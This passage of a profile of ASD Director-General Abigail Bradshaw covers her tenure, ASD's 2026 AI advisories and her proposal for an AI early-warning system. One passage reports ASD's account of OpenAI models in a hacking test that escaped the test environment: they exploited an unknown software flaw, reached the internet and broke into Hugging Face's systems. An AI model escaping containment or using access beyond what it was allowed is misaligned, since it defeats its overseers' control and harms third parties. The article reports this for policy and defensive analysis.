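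An Australian Senate committee raised the declarations with ASD in December 2025. Its summary of the meeting refers to the Inspector-General's "investigations into ASD procurements", which is hard to reconcile with ASD's description of an operational matter, unless the procurement was for an operation. ASD was defending its own head in its statement, but the Inspector-General can check the statement because the office has access to all of ASD's documents.

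## Director-General of ASD since September 2024

On 26 August 2024 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Marles announced that they were recommending Bradshaw to the Governor-General as the next Director-General of ASD. She would start on 6 September if the Federal Executive Council approved. The Council must have approved by 30 September, when Bradshaw signed the *ASD Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) as Director-General. That report covers the year to June 2024, so it describes ASD's work under her predecessor, Rachel Noble.

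Noble had led ASD since February 2020. Capital Brief reported that she had decided to leave a few months earlier than expected and did not seek a second term. It regarded Bradshaw as the obvious successor. Noble was the first woman to head an Australian intelligence agency established by statute. The Record noted that Bradshaw is the second woman to lead ASD.

In the Prime Minister's release, Albanese said Bradshaw's expertise in cyber and national security would be "critically important" at a time of complex strategic challenges. Marles cited her experience in crisis management and incident response, and credited her with strengthening relationships with private network owners and Five Eyes partners. Neither mentioned experience running signals intelligence, ASD's oldest business and the largest new part of her job.

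In her own statement, Bradshaw promised that ASD would continue to support the Defence Force, collect foreign signals intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and protect Australians from cyber threats.

### Running the whole agency

As Director-General, Bradshaw is responsible for spying on foreign communications and hacking foreign targets, as well as for the ACSC's defensive work. She is also the agency's "accountable authority", which makes her legally responsible for how it spends money and measures its performance.

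According to the *ASD Corporate Plan 2025-26*, an Executive Committee helps her oversee all of this and decides how much operational and corporate risk the agency will tolerate. The plan's main risk categories include intelligence failure, "operational exposure" and "loss of licence to operate", which presumably means losing the trust of the public or the government. Bradshaw had managed risk for Home Affairs, but a mistake at ASD could reveal to a foreign government that Australia was intercepting its communications.

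The government said in August 2024 that it would choose a new head of the ACSC later. Stephanie Crowe had the job by March 2025, when she appeared on the organisation chart in the Australian Signals Directorate's budget statement. Crowe now signs some of the cyber security warnings that Bradshaw would once have signed.

The wider job also makes conflicts of interest harder to manage. The head of a centre can leave a sensitive decision to a colleague outside her command, but everyone at ASD ultimately reports to the Director-General, so keeping her out of a decision depends more on written records and outside inspection. When ASD defended Bradshaw's declarations in November 2025, it said she had made them in writing and verbally in meetings.

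### Intelligence and offensive operations

Bradshaw reviewed her first year as Director-General in the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), which she signed on 9 September 2025. She wrote that ASD had given the government insight into military developments and the intentions of foreign adversaries. She did not name a country or a decision that the intelligence had influenced, which is normal for a signals agency but means outsiders cannot check the claim.

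She gave slightly more detail about cyber operations, saying that ASD had dismantled online infrastructure that foreign criminals used against Australians, joined other countries in publicly blaming state-sponsored hackers for attacks, and supported Australia's first cyber sanction against an organisation rather than a person. She also mentioned a program to declassify ASD material.

In an interview with Powell, apparently from 2025, Bradshaw called the operation against a Russian criminal network one of ASD's "most complex and longest" offensive operations and dated it to the first half of that year. The network stored stolen data on servers in Europe and sold tools, some of which used AI, for stealing more.

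Bradshaw did not estimate how much crime the operation prevented, and criminals who lose one set of servers can often rent another. She would not describe ASD's computing power, saying "we talk about what we do, not how we do it".

She told Powell that businesses should worry more about attacks that stop services, which she said were less likely than data theft but would do more harm. That seems a sensible correction after the Optus and Medibank attacks, which had made the theft of personal records the most familiar kind of cyber attack in Australia. ASD concentrates on organisations such as energy providers, banks, airports and ports, where an interruption could quickly affect people who have never dealt with the company under attack. It also helps secure the networks used in elections, but it does not monitor disinformation.

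Bradshaw said REDSPICE had almost doubled ASD's workforce and that about 40 per cent of staff now worked outside Canberra, including some alongside Five Eyes partners. She said ASD had also doubled its work searching for intruders on the networks of critical infrastructure companies. The Australian Department of Defence's *Annual Cyber Threat Report highlights persistent threat to individuals* (2025) similarly claims that REDSPICE had doubled ASD's capacity to help private organisations that consent to its help. Both claims come from inside the Defence portfolio, and neither includes the number of teams or the number of intruders found.

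ASD's score for its own performance is not much help here because it gives all targets equal weight. Under the 2025–26 plan, ASD measures success by the proportion of performance targets it meets, so missing an important target would lower the score no more than missing a minor one.

### ASD's advice on AI

Bradshaw's review of 2024–25 did not mention AI, though ASD's corporate plan from about the same time promised investment in it. A year later, in her introduction to the 2026–27 plan, she named AI and quantum computing as technological shifts that ASD was preparing for. She wrote that the agency would work more with foreign partners and "critically with industry" (Australian Signals Directorate).

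Several events in 2026 help explain the change. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with advanced cyber security abilities. ASD published information on the implications of such models two days later. On 30 April, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) updated its advice, saying there was now a clearer picture of the new models' abilities and limits.

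On 22 June 2026, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies, two of them American, issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They predicted that the most advanced AI models would exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Crowe signed for Australia. Bradshaw did not sign, but she is unlikely to have disagreed with a warning her agency promoted.

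The signatories gave no data to support their timetable. They advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, replace unsupported software, limit access to important systems and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. The advice would be worth following even if their timetable were wrong, because ordinary hackers exploit the same weaknesses.

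In a statement a month later, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave a more concrete example. OpenAI had tested a combination of its models on a difficult hacking exercise, and the models looked for the answer outside the test. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was running, used it to reach the internet, and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models.

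ASD stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict hacking. This matters for judging what an ordinary customer could do with the models, but it is less reassuring about containment, because OpenAI had meant to keep the test isolated and failed.

ASD still encouraged organisations to use AI agents, which are AI systems that can operate software and take a series of actions with little supervision. It advised organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give an agent only the access it needs, record what it does, and require a person to approve important actions.

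### The call for an early warning system

Bradshaw discussed these dangers on 14 September 2026 at a one-day event that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) organised in Canberra. ASPI's *TSD Artificial Intelligence Masterclass* describes it as a meeting of political leaders, officials, industry and civil society. According to ASPI's *Program*, she had a half-hour session with the institute's executive director, Justin Bassi, on topics including AI-enabled attacks and the balance between attack and defence. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic had their own sessions that day.

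Her main proposal was an early warning system, which she said exists for cyber threats but which "we don't yet have … formalized in an AI context" (Xinhua). The word "formalized" suggests that ASD already hears about some AI risks informally, through contacts at companies or in allied governments.

She also warned that attackers using AI could exploit outdated technology in government and business. Manufacturers eventually stop issuing fixes for old software, so flaws found later remain unpatched. If AI lets attackers find these flaws with less effort, old systems once too obscure to be worth attacking become reasonable targets. The Five Eyes agencies had made the same point in June, calling unsupported systems "strategic liabilities".

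Bradshaw also wanted organisations to use AI to defend themselves, and said intelligence and security agencies must work with AI companies to spot risks early. In the remarks Xinhua reported, she did not say who would run a warning system, what it would cover or whether companies would have to take part.

ASD's cyber warnings usually start with an attacker its analysts are watching or a known software flaw. Sometimes they start when several victims report attacks with something in common. In August 2025, for example, technical evidence from victims of the Akira ransomware group pointed to a known flaw in SonicWall equipment, Martin reported. ASD identified almost 1,000 devices in Australia that might be vulnerable and about 40 organisations that might be exposed. ASD said the attacks declined after it published an alert.

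ASD also shares warnings in bulk. By October 2025 its automated network was sharing millions of indicators of compromise with hundreds of organisations. ASD's partnership program had more than 133,000 partners, fewer than in 2023, though ASD may have changed how it counts them. At a public-sector event in 2025, James Kay said partners received early warning of "threats we can't publish publicly" (Public Sector Network's *GIW Federal 2025*).

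The first people to notice a danger from AI may work for the company that built the model. They may find during testing that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into computers, or notice that customers are using a released one for crime. ASD would probably not see either on Australian networks until someone used the model in an attack. A formal system could specify what companies should report, how quickly and to whom, and how ASD would pass the information to the organisations at risk.

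In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the models had found an unknown flaw in another company's software, which other organisations might also have been using. A prompt report could have let ASD warn those organisations and anyone running a platform like Hugging Face. ASD did not say in its July statement when or how it learned of the test, so it's unclear whether it would have found out sooner through a formal system.

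The Lowy Institute's *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*, published in October, supports the general idea but does not discuss Bradshaw's proposal. It argues that a slowdown in AI development is very unlikely because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants one, and that governments should therefore concentrate on how quickly they can detect an AI incident, work out what happened and tell the people who have to respond.

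ASD already struggles to get incident reports. Only 35 per cent of federal government bodies told it about at least half of the incidents they observed in 2024–25, according to iTnews, so it would be optimistic to expect full voluntary disclosure from a foreign company worried about its reputation. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so ASD would have far fewer organisations to persuade.

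A larger gap is that a developer can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers. The Canberra event's organisers noted in their program that Chinese developers prefer to release models this way. A warning system built around American companies could therefore miss many criminals, though it might still warn of abilities that downloadable models would acquire later.

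Warnings also have to be specific enough to act on. A warning that a powerful new model is coming would mostly repeat the June advice. A network administrator would find it much more useful to know the name of a vulnerable program or how a model got past a defence. AI companies may be reluctant to share such details widely because attackers could use them too.

Two days before the event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to check models' safety. On the day of Bradshaw's session, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for AI policy, responded that he did not want to leave the rules "to the companies" or "to the superpowers". His position is compatible with hers, since a government can set its own rules while relying on companies for information. But greater reliance on their goodwill may make it more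 awkward for the government to regulate them.

### The threat report of October 2026

ASD published its next assessment, the *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, on 26 October. In it, ASD advised that organisations "must embrace AI" to improve their resilience while preparing for malicious uses of it, which matched Bradshaw's advice in September. ASD used some AI tools to compile the report, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

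The report recorded more than 4,400 notifications, almost 80 per cent more than the year before. More than 2,100 organisations received theirs through collective notices. The warnings helped victims identify over 360 incidents, or roughly one for every 12 notifications. That ratio is hard to judge because a company that fixes a flaw in time has no incident to identify.

The 80 per cent increase in notifications may not reflect an equal increase in danger, because ASD had more staff looking for threats and a single alert about one popular program can add hundreds of notifications. ASD thought a 20 per cent rise in recorded attacks likely reflected better awareness and reporting. As Martin pointed out in The Record, ASD did not disclose how many attacks its warnings had prevented or how many recipients had acted on them. Some recipients may have mistaken the warning for a scam, since ASD advised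 anyone who doubted a call to ring its hotline and quote a reference number.

Martin also questioned the evidence on AI. ASD wrote that defenders once had months to install a security fix and now had "days, sometimes only hours", but it provided no data directly linking AI to the change. Bradshaw had told senators about flaws exploited within days in 2022, before the models that worried ASD in 2026 existed, which strengthens Martin's objection. AI may explain the further drop to hours, but to show that, ASD would need to compare attacks that used AI with those that did not.

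The objection is to ASD's evidence for a trend. There is little doubt that AI can find and exploit serious flaws, as OpenAI's models did in the July test. In the days around the report's release, governments and companies were hurrying to fix critical flaws that an OpenAI model had helped find in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

Marles used the document's strongest language about AI in his foreword, calling it "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" and saying it let attackers work at "unprecedented scale, speed and sophistication". The Straits Times, using a story from the news agency AFP, attributed the same passage to "the report" in an article that opened with a warning from the cyber security agency. A reader could easily mistake the minister's words for the judgement of ASD's analysts or of Bradshaw.

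Headlines can cause the same confusion. The "intelligence chief" in Xinhua's September headline was Bradshaw, but the Australian "spy chief" in another headline may be Mike Burgess, who heads ASIO, the domestic security agency. Burgess's warnings about espionage and foreign interference come from a different organisation with different sources.

Marles and ASD also described the threat from AI differently, which matters for the early warning proposal. Marles wrote that "new threats have emerged" in recent weeks from the unintended actions of AI agents and from model testing, but he named no incidents. Elsewhere in the report, ASD acknowledged that AI had "not introduced new cyber threats". Both statements can be true if ASD meant that criminals were using familiar methods faster and Marles meant that systems had caused harm without anyone intending an attack. ASD could respond to faster criminals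 largely by sending its existing warnings sooner. Unintended harm is harder for an intelligence agency to detect because there may be no hostile group to watch beforehand.
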